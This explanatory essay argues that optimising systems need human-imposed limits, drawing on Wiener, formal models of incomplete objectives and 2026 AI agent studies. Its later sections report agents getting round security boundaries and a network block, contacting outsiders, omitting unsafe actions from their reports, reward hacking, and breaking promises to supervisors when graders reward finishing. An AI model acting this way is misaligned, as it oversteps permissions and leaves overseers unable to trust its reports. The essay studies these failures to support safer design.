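# Why complex automated systems need human curbs, and why their failures are hard to foresee

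## What optimising systems and curbs are

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or settings that score highest on some measure. Route planners, trading programs and the software that orders a social media feed all work this way, and so does the training of most artificial intelligence (AI). The measure rarely covers everything people care about, and mathematicians and engineers have been asking for more than sixty years what happens to the things it leaves out. In one of the earliest examples, from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, a huge stock of unsellable bottles may have bankrupted him.

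An optimiser's objective is the measure that people set it to raise, which in the factory is the number of bottles. The chapter *Reasoning with Constraints* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an optimisation problem as a set of variables, a function that assigns a number to every complete choice of their values, and a rule for which number is best, usually the largest or the smallest. The factory's variables might be the speed of the line, the number of shifts and the amount of glass on order. The function counts bottles, the rule is that the largest number is best, and no part of the problem includes the owner's bank balance.

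The owner wanted an income, and bottles stood in for it because they are easy to count. A measurable stand-in that omits or distorts part of what people want is called a proxy objective. It can work well for years. While every bottle sells, output and income rise together, and nobody has a reason to tell them apart. Wiener, who also worried that machines act faster than people can check them, gave a more serious example. Engineers could not train a machine for push-button war on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

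### Indifference, hostility and malfunction

Wiener's factory is indifferent to its owner's solvency, meaning that it gives solvency no weight, for or against. To distinguish this from hostility, suppose the factory's score is B + wS, where B is the number of bottles, S measures the owner's solvency, and w is the weight on S. If w is positive, the factory would make somewhat fewer bottles to keep the owner solvent. If w is negative, it would make fewer bottles to ruin him, which would be hostility. If w is zero, it would not make fewer bottles for either purpose.

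Folk tales tend to mix indifference with malice. Wiener's list of stories about literal-minded magic includes the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns, and the fisherman of the *Arabian Nights*, who lets a genie out of its prison. The broom places zero weight on the boy's life, whereas the genie places negative weight on the fisherman's because it has vowed to destroy him. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, repeat a well-known line about an imagined machine far cleverer than people. Like the broom, the machine "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but it can find another use for the atoms in your body.

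As that line suggests, a system can still affect something to which its objective gives zero weight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. In the bottle factory, warehouse stock is one of those other variables, and it climbs because every bottle has to go somewhere.

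The word "often" matters here because some variables left out of the objective don't change. The colour of the office door stays the same, since repainting it yields no bottles. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on a web forum for AI safety research, questions whether Russell's claim holds in general. It probably holds when the optimiser drives the variables it measures to unusual values. It is less clear whether it holds when those variables only need to reach plausible values. For example, a factory with an order for ten thousand bottles a day, and no reward for more, might never fill its warehouse.

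Malfunction is a separate problem. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, gives the standard engineering definitions, under which a system fails when it does not perform a required function within specified limits. A jammed filling line has failed in this sense, but Wiener's factory has not, because it fully meets its specification, the statement of what it should and should not do. Clearing the jam ends the trouble on the filling line, whereas fixing every small fault in Wiener's factory would bankrupt the owner sooner.

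Something similar now happens with AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools over many steps rather than only answer questions. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan describe a case that came to light in August 2026, in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. They write that software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas agents increasingly fail by carrying on. This agent plainly did not break down, and a crash would have left the other gym-goers with their places. Nobody can tell from one case whether the agent gave those people's bookings no weight or too little.

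### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen goods and uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and writes a reply, and it can issue a refund without anyone's approval. The managers score it on complaints closed per hour. Every week, a tuning program tests several versions of the agent's written instructions on live customers and keeps the version that scores highest. The shop therefore has an optimiser, even if nothing inside the agent's language model represents the score, because the tuning program searches for instructions that raise it.

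Suppose investigating a complaint properly takes six minutes and paying a refund on the spot takes thirty seconds. A version that investigates closes ten complaints an hour, and a version that pays everyone closes 120. At an average of £40 a refund, paying everyone costs the shop £4,800 an hour. The tuning program still keeps the version that pays everyone, because its measure doesn't include the money spent on refunds.

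The measure doesn't include fair treatment of customers either. A version of the agent that rejected every claim with a polite form letter would score about as well. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a similar insurance agent, which clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. Closing complaints without answering them might score even higher, because an angry customer will open a new complaint that the agent can also close.

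### A deployment and its parts

The language model is only one part of what people tend to call "the AI". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that existing definitions often fail to distinguish clearly between a model and a system. They propose that "model" should mean only the trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture, which fixes the calculations that use them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects these parts. By these definitions, the standing instructions that the shop writes for its agent and the documents the agent looks up are outside the model.

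European law distinguishes models from systems in much the same way. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, and European Commission guidance typically treats an AI agent as a system for that reason. Liability can depend on the difference. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added around the model elicited the behaviour.

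A deployment is wider still and includes the model and the data, software, tools, users and staff it works with. The shop rents its model from an AI company. The data feeds are order records, the courier's tracking updates and the refund policy. The surrounding software passes text in and out of the model and includes the ticketing system, a filter for abusive messages and the tuning program. The agent's tools are functions that let it send email and pay refunds. The users are the customers. The deployment also interacts with other automated systems, such as the bank's fraud detector and a stock program that counts every refund as a returned saucepan. The staff are two supervisors, an engineer, and the manager who chose the score.

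The learned part can be a small share of the whole system. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, estimated that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which carries data into and out of ready-made packages. That is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and it predates today's chatbots. One of the paper's examples could apply to the kitchen shop. A company changes its product numbers but leaves both the old and new ones in its data, and the model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions go wrong even though nobody has changed the model.

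Where a deployment ends is partly a matter of choice. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing dangers in engineered systems, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise drawing the boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. By that rule, the shop's staff are inside and its customers mostly outside. For an AI agent, however, leaving out the customers would lose too much, because the model acts on what they type.

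### Failure modes and hazards

Electropedia, an online dictionary of engineering terms, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". For example, a valve does not open, a timeout ends too early, or a person leaves out a step. This definition assumes that something has failed, but nothing failed in Wiener's factory. For optimisers, the term needs to cover any distinct way a system can go wrong, whether or not a part has broken. The refund agent's failure modes include paying every claim and quoting last year's refund policy because nobody updated the file.

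*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes of applications that use large language models into errors of reasoning, problems with input and context, and operational faults such as calls to tools that do not exist. Vinay concludes that all fifteen are failures of the system and not of the model. This is too broad, because Vinay's own account places the five reasoning errors, including invented facts, inside the model. The conclusion fits the other ten better. A better model may not help much when a conversation grows so long that the model can no longer take in the customer's first message, or when an outside service changes its data format.

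Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the closest town, which the plant's engineers do not control. A component failure, such as brake failure, can cause a hazard but does not count as one.

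For the refund agent, one hazard is that the shop is paying out money it does not owe. This might cost the shop a few hundred pounds on a quiet day, but could bankrupt it if members of a bargain-hunting forum notice. Several failure modes lead to this hazard, including the version of the instructions that makes the agent pay everyone, an out-of-date policy file, and a tracking feed that marks delivered parcels as lost. How far a failure spreads depends partly on how many unplanned ways the parts affect one another (interactive complexity) and how little slack there is between them (tight coupling).

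### Five places to put a curb

Leveson and Thomas derive limits by restating each hazard as a requirement, so that "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". They treat enforcement separately, listing methods that range from interlocks and barriers to operating procedures, insurance, regulation and the courts. A curb is any such limit that people place on an automated system from outside its objective. Leveson and Thomas sort limits by what they are made of, but for optimisers it is more useful to sort them by where they act.

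A curb can act on the objective. A firm that pays its salespeople by the sale may take the commission back when a customer returns the goods. This resembles what *Optimization*, a section in a newer edition of the same AI textbook, calls a soft constraint, a penalty added to the sum the optimiser tries to minimise. This kind of curb is unusual because it becomes part of the objective. It still counts as a curb because people add it from outside to restrain something the original measure ignored.

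Other curbs limit the actions a system can take. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open. This is a hard constraint, which rules out an action no matter how much it would raise the system's score. A soft constraint allows the action but lowers the score for taking it.

Some curbs limit the speed or size of an action without forbidding it, as a cash machine's daily maximum does. Others block an action until somebody approves it. Many charities, for example, require two signatures on a large cheque. Still others act only while the system is running or after it has finished. An escalator has a red button that stops it, and a bank can reverse a card payment that the cardholder never authorised.

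The shop could put a curb on its refund agent in any of these places:

| Where the curb acts | A curb on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The objective | The agent loses points when the same customer complains again within a week |
| Permitted actions | Refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order |
| Speed or size | The agent can pay out no more than £500 an hour |
| Approval before an action | A supervisor must agree to any refund above £100 |
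| Stopping or reversing afterwards | A supervisor can switch off the refund tool, and the shop can cancel a refund for 24 hours before the money leaves |

These kinds of curb overlap. A ban on refunds above £200 limits both size and permitted actions. The supervisor's rule in the table combines approval with a size threshold, since the agent pays anything up to £100 without approval.

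## The argument that an indifferent optimiser needs outside limits

Every one of those curbs costs the shop something. Supervisors draw salaries, and a cap of £500 an hour holds up honest claims on a busy day. The argument for paying that price has five steps:

1. An automated system acts to raise its objective.
2. The objective leaves out some of the things people value.
3. Those things compete with the objective for limited resources, such as money, space or attention.
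4. Strong optimisation therefore runs them down.
5. The system acts faster than people notice the damage.

The conclusion is that limits have to come from outside the objective, and that people have to put them in place beforehand.

The first four steps support the claim that the limit must come from outside, because nothing in the bottle factory's objective would ever make it stop. But an owner who could watch the warehouse filling up would not need to plan ahead, since he could turn off the line once the stock looked too big. The fifth step rules this out. Where that step is false, people can safely wait and see.

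### Wiener on speed

Wiener made the case for the fifth step in the journal *Science* in May 1960. He argued that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but that this may take them much longer than the machine takes to finish its work, so their criticism may come too late to matter. In the same way, a car can hit a wall before its driver reacts to seeing it. Wiener was attacking a popular belief that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it except what they have put in.

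An off switch does not solve this problem by itself. Wiener described patients with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up even though their muscles may work well, because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Someone with a working off switch but no information about what the machine is doing is just as helpless. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, there is a spell to stop the broom, but the boy might have drowned while looking for it in his master's library.

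Machines that learn make the information harder to get. Wiener's main example was an IBM draughts (checkers) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that such programming leaves designers and operators without a useful understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

The bottle factory is a weaker example of speed. Six months is plenty of time to count bottles, so the problem was that nobody looked. The argument depends on harm building up before anyone notices, and even a slow machine can do enough harm if people rarely check on it.

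Wiener's advice in 1960 also differed from the conclusion above. He wrote that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He was asking for a better objective and did not mention a limit outside it. He came closer to asking for such a limit in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he finished in 1963. People usually get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. If a machine does the comparing and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, catastrophe becomes much more likely. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree.

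In the same book, Wiener warned that fail-safe devices are useful against dangers that people understand but nearly useless against dangers they have not recognised. A fail-safe device makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a faulty pump empties itself instead of exploding. Many of the curbs on the refund agent have the same limit. The shop would probably not require refunds to go back to the original card unless somebody had thought of refunds going elsewhere.

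### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September, defending the belief that Wiener had attacked. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in the abridged version given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. A fuller version of the sentence in the newsletter Pessimists Archive includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

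Samuel was right that a bottle factory has no will, but the argument does not need it to have one. The factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. The harm arises from what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions. The owner intends to make bottles, so the factory buys more glass, and the purchases empty his bank account, although nobody intended that. Wiener had made much the same point in a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, which Pessimists Archive quotes. He predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else.

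Samuel's reply works better against another warning in Wiener's 1960 paper, that machines might come to dominate people much as a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. That comparison is weaker if machines have no wills.

In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation of why his draughts program beat him. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel still expected people to stay ahead of machines, because teaching machines more would require people to understand more. But a programmer can understand how to teach a program draughts and still be unable to follow its analysis in the few seconds before it moves.

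Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". His complaint about blame is fair, since whoever chose the factory's objective is at fault for what happened. But it is a poor reason to do without limits, because limits are more useful to people who expect to make mistakes in choosing objectives.

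### A model of an incomplete objective

Wiener and Samuel argued mostly by analogy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses the middle of the argument mathematically. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the value of a state, U, rises with each of them. The possible states are those where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so when C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

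The person acts through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The robot's proxy objective depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot moves step by step through possible states, and its score on the proxy objective approaches the highest achievable value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies when the proxy is continuous and always rises with the attributes it counts. If the robot then settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the room this frees to raise an attribute the proxy counts, so it would not yet have settled. The theorem does not show that being at the floor is bad, and they point out that the final state might even be the best one.

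The second theorem is about harm and needs two conditions. The first is that, for any level of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much is compact, which here means that it does not run off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. When both hold, full optimisation of the incomplete proxy will end at or below any chosen level of value, however low.

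Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, a robot can increase some incomplete proxy as far as possible while value keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns are one common reason the condition holds. If each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile.

### A worked example

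Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (d). The feed's value is a + b + c + d. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. The designers score the feed only on a and b, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

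The feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is worth 16, and no attribute can fall below 0. Suppose also that the robot raises a and b together, lowers c and d together, and wastes nothing.

| State (a, b, c, d) | Score (a + b) | Value (a + b + c + d) | Value saved by stopping here instead of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 1.9 |
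| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 5.9 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 | 5.3 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 1.9 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

Optimising the wrong objective does a lot of good at first. Near the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5), where the feed is at its best, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by an equal amount. By (7, 7, 1, 1), it reduces diversity by seven times as much, and the feed's value to the owner is back to 16. The remaining rise in the score is about 1 percent of the total, and it lowers the value to the owner from 16 to 14.1.

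Anyone who watched only the score would see it rise the whole way and have no reason to stop. But the stop does not need to be precise. If the score rises by one point a day, the feed is at its best after eight days and back to its starting value after twelve. Stopping at any time in those twelve days leaves the owner no worse off than before. After that, diversity and well-being reach zero in about three and a half hours. If the score rises by one point a second, the owner has twelve seconds to stop without ending up worse off.

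The final loss is modest because the floor is 0. The unlimited harm in the second theorem requires something that can get far worse than zero. The sum of squares does not suit that case, because below zero a worse community would use up more of the budget of 100 instead of freeing some of it. The example shows how an optimiser can overshoot the best state, but it does not support the claim that the result must be a catastrophe.

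### Freezing and revising the objective

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot to change anything its objective leaves out. Any gain in a suitably built proxy is then a real gain. In the worked example, though, this curb would prevent the benefit along with the harm. The feed starts at the limit of what is possible, so with c and d fixed at 7, there is no room to raise a or b. The owner stays at 16 and misses the 4 available points.

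Their other remedy is for the person to return at regular intervals and decide whether to keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. This fails if the robot can be wasteful. Between visits, it might destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices an attribute missing from its objective only as far as its gains require.

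If the robot is efficient, small improvements in the score are provably real improvements when the objective contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At (1, 1, 7, 7), these are revenue and engagement quality, so the designers chose well, but they should not have left the objective unchanged afterwards. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four attributes add the same amount, and the owner should stop the robot. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the objective should contain diversity and well-being instead.

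The guarantee holds only if the robot cannot go far between reviews. The farthest it can go is its top speed multiplied by the time between reviews, so a robot twice as fast needs reviews twice as often. This makes Wiener's worry about speed precise. The guarantee also requires the robot to leave people able to change its objective.

Combining the two remedies can reach the best state. At each review, the owner scores the attribute that adds the most value for its resources and the one that adds the least, and freezes the others. In the worked example, scoring a and c moves the feed from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), which is worth 18. Scoring b and d then moves it to (5, 5, 5, 5). However, someone now has to measure diversity and well-being. The model limits how many attributes an objective can contain, but real designers are often limited by which ones they can measure.

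The model also assumes that damage can be repaired late. An owner who finds the feed at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) can start scoring c and d and bring them back. Real harm is sometimes permanent, and Wiener was worried about actions nobody could reverse. Where people can easily undo the damage, they have much less need to set limits beforehand.

### Objections to the steps

An optimiser may be able to pursue its objective without reducing the things the objective omits, either indefinitely or for a while. If the feed started at (1, 1, 5, 5), it would be using only 52 of its 100 units. The robot could raise a and b to 5 each without touching c or d, which would increase value from 12 to 20. Many real systems have slack like this, and removing waste is a large part of what people want from optimisers. But once the slack ran out, the robot would still go on to (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), as before.

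An objective with a ceiling might stop it. Suppose the robot earned nothing extra for scoring above 10. An efficient robot would then have no reason to go past (5, 5, 5, 5). A wasteful one could still finish at (5, 5, 0, 0), which also scores 10 but is worth half as much to the owner. Someone therefore has to check in each deployment whether the omitted things are harmed, and a ceiling helps only if something also discourages waste.

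Weak optimisation is another way to avoid the problem. The feed's owner gains from the first eight points of optimisation, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that experiments with AI models have found a similar rise and fall. Wiener thought people had got away with stating their purposes crudely only because their machines could do so little.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the risk of disaster rises with an agent's power. The agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. One of the paper's rules for optimisation multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for it and k is the agent's power, and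 then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 percent at k = 0, about 31 percent at k = 1 and about 70 percent at k = 10, and a crash is almost certain at k = 100.

This shows that a weak optimiser with a bad objective can be fairly harmless. But unless optimisers stay weak on their own, somebody has to keep them weak, and a limit on strength is itself a curb. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose from, say, the top tenth of actions instead of always taking the best. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, with fixed objectives that score outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limits on capability.

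A more promising objection is that a proxy can be good enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a correlation between a proxy and its target does not make the proxy safe to maximise, but adds that not every proxy becomes harmful. Whether one does depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Cross and colleagues report that a 2026 review by Neth criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. A simplified proxy might instead include every attribute but weight some wrongly.

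In the worked example, a rough guess about well-being would help the owner far more than a perfect measure of revenue. If the designers gave c and d half their proper weight, the robot would finish near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), which is worth about 19, compared with 16 at the start. Even with one-seventh of the proper weight, the owner would break even.

Cross and colleagues show that such luck is not guaranteed. They imagine that designers test an agent's values and accept it if it misjudges no more than a certain share of possible states. Suppose there are 100 states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and people consider none of them perfect. An agent that misjudges only the worst state, rating it above all the others, could pass the test. Given unlimited power, it would bring about that state.

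If people rate 20 of the states as perfect, and some of the rest as better than others, the agent would have to misjudge at least 21 states. It would have to rate the worst state too high and all 20 perfect states too low, because otherwise a perfect state would at least tie for first place. These theorems show which agents could pass the test, but not how often training would produce a disastrous one, so they weaken the objection without refuting it.

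A small error in the reward can also lead an optimiser to ignore the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that rewards reaching the goal but also gives a little reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 but is followed by 99 steps that give nothing, an average of 1 per step. If waiting in the intermediate state gives 5 per step, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal, even though the proxy is wrong about only one state, and by only a twentieth of the goal's reward.

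Finally, markets or rivals might correct a bad objective before it does much damage. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) recalls a related warning from Burck in 1964, that nothing would leave a company more exposed to smart competitors than handing its responsibilities to a machine. Firms do face this pressure when they pay for their own mistakes. The kitchen shop loses £4,800 an hour while its agent pays everyone, so it would notice even if it had no interest in AI safety.

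Competition does less for people outside the firm. In the worked example, a rival feed that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would earn about 29 percent less from advertising than one that ran to the end. Unless users notice the difference and can easily switch, the better feed goes out of business. The people in charge may also leave before the market corrects the problem. In a passage quoted by the linguistics blog Language Log, Wiener remarks that nothing in industrial tradition forbids an industrialist to take a quick profit and leave before the crash. Even when the market punishes the right person, the punishment can come too late to help him, as it did for the owner of the bottle factory.

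## Whether today's AI systems are indifferent optimisers

The argument's first step is that an automated system acts to raise its objective. This is true of the bottle factory because Wiener imagined it that way, but it is less obviously true of a language model. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The training program is an optimiser. The model it produces may also be one, or it may only have habits that scored well.

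People who study these models explain their failures in three main ways. On the pursuit account, a model pursues its task, or its grader's approval, and gives no weight to unstated limits, which would make it an indifferent optimiser. On the values account, training has given the model reasonably good values, so it gives weight to things the task leaves out. On the noise account, its failures serve no goal, like those of a machine with a loose wire.

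Suppose the kitchen shop's order database goes down while the refund agent is handling a claim. If the pursuit account is right, the agent will probably close the complaint anyway, perhaps by paying without checking. An agent with good values would tell the customer about the delay or ask a supervisor. A noisy agent might do any of these things or quote the wrong policy, and might act differently if the shop ran the same case again.

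| Test | Pursuit | Values | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the task | The agent gets round it, crossing unstated limits | The agent stops or asks | No consistent response |
| The grader rewards worse conduct | Conduct gets worse | Conduct stays much the same | Little connection |
| The same task runs many times | The same kinds of violation recur | Violations are rare | The failures differ from run to run |

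### Harmless errors in an agent's surroundings

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a simulated computing environment that could produce seven ordinary errors. Four involved the agent's own computer: a missing file, a missing piece of software, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a protected file. The other three were a web page that did not exist, a page without the requested details, and a site that refused further requests because it had received too many. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them to do anything harmful.

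The main tests covered four agent systems (software that connects a model to tools): OpenAI Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. These systems ran on eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, though not in every combination, and GPT-5 was used in the most runs. A small pilot added Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85 percent) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Jha and colleagues call this an accidental meltdown. The affected runs had two such behaviours on average, and every pairing of model and agent system produced some. The behaviours fell into five categories:

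- searching well beyond what the task required
- misreporting what the agent had done or found
- contacting outsiders without permission
- weakening or getting round security boundaries
- seeking or disclosing private or protected information

The agents' final reports left out about half of these behaviours. Some of the omitted behaviours were plans that came to nothing, but the agents also did not mention 41 percent of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they had carried out successfully.

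In one run, a site kept refusing an agent's requests for a dataset. The agent widened its search, found the site owner's contact details and sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the data. In an early trial, another agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of them contained a safety benchmark with sample requests for help making a biological weapon. The team lost access to its OpenAI account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

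Jha and colleagues also ran the tasks without errors. In 406 successful error-free runs, they found two harmful behaviours of low severity, one of medium severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 when there was an error. Leaving out the error-free runs in which the agent failed may make normal conditions look slightly too safe, but those runs are unlikely to explain a difference of about 160-fold.

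Good values would explain the clean record in error-free runs, and the pursuit account would also explain it, because when the file is where the user said it was, the quickest way to finish the task crosses no boundary. Similarly, the social media feed in the previous section could raise its score without harming anyone while it still had unused room.

The agents' behaviour after the errors fits the pursuit of a goal better than random malfunction. Most of the unsafe behaviour was a way of getting the file or something like it, whereas random faults would be as likely to lead away from the file as towards it. With GPT-5, the agents attempted between 74 and 98 percent of the unsafe behaviours they planned, depending on the agent system. Five of the thirteen specific behaviours in the study became steadily more common from older to newer OpenAI models and from smaller to larger ones. Increasing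 GPT-5's reasoning effort did not reduce the rate of unsafe behaviour.

It is harder to tell whether the agents gave the boundaries no weight or too little. About a third of the runs with errors had no serious violation. In the Claude Code pilot, one agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It met a network block, stopped, and recorded what it had found. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches the user's goal then restarted it, and it got round the block. This agent seems to have given the block some weight, but less than it gave the instruction to keep going.

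The software around the model also affected its behaviour. When all four main systems ran on GPT-5, Codex produced 85.5 percent of the false or unsupported claims, while HAL produced 57.8 percent of the contact with outsiders. A company that tested a model in one system would learn only a limited amount about how it behaves in another.

### How far to trust the meltdown figures

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, did most of the grading. Experts agreed with it on the type of behaviour in 96.5 percent of a sample of 260 and on severity in 89.2 percent. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded 150 runs that the first had marked as meltdowns, and it agreed in 82 percent of cases. If the second model was right in every disagreement, and the sample was typical, the overall meltdown rate would fall from about 65 percent to about 53 percent.

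That check could catch false alarms but not missed meltdowns, because it covered only runs already marked as meltdowns. The categories also came from runs of GPT-5, so the method might be worse at recognising unusual behaviour by other companies' models. Some of the judgements are debatable, because a helpful human assistant might also email someone to ask for a missing dataset.

The 64.85 percent figure applies only to runs with an error and depends on which errors the researchers chose, so it also isn't the chance that an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. The missing web page accounted for 120 of the 228 error runs that each main system made with GPT-5. Jha and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound because they tested only single errors from a fixed list. That description is reasonable for the range of things that can go wrong, but it doesn't show that meltdowns are more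 frequent in real use.

### What happens when the grader's preferences change

An agent that will do anything to finish its task may be pursuing the task itself or the approval of whoever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information stored in the model that affects what it does.

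Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a simulated boat that earned points by spinning. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly. That model is reward-seeking even though its work is what the designers wanted.

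This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred some behaviour f and the developer preferred its opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Their measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

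gap = R(grader wants f, developer does not) − R(developer wants f, grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. The documents have to include the developer's opposing preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the developer's too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please one known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The first tests used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the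 gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early copy broke the promise 40 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent, which widened the gap from 16 points to 78.

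The late copy was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Reinforcement learning had made promise-keeping depend on the grader, as the pursuit account predicts, rather than simply making the model worse at keeping promises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar result for a test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

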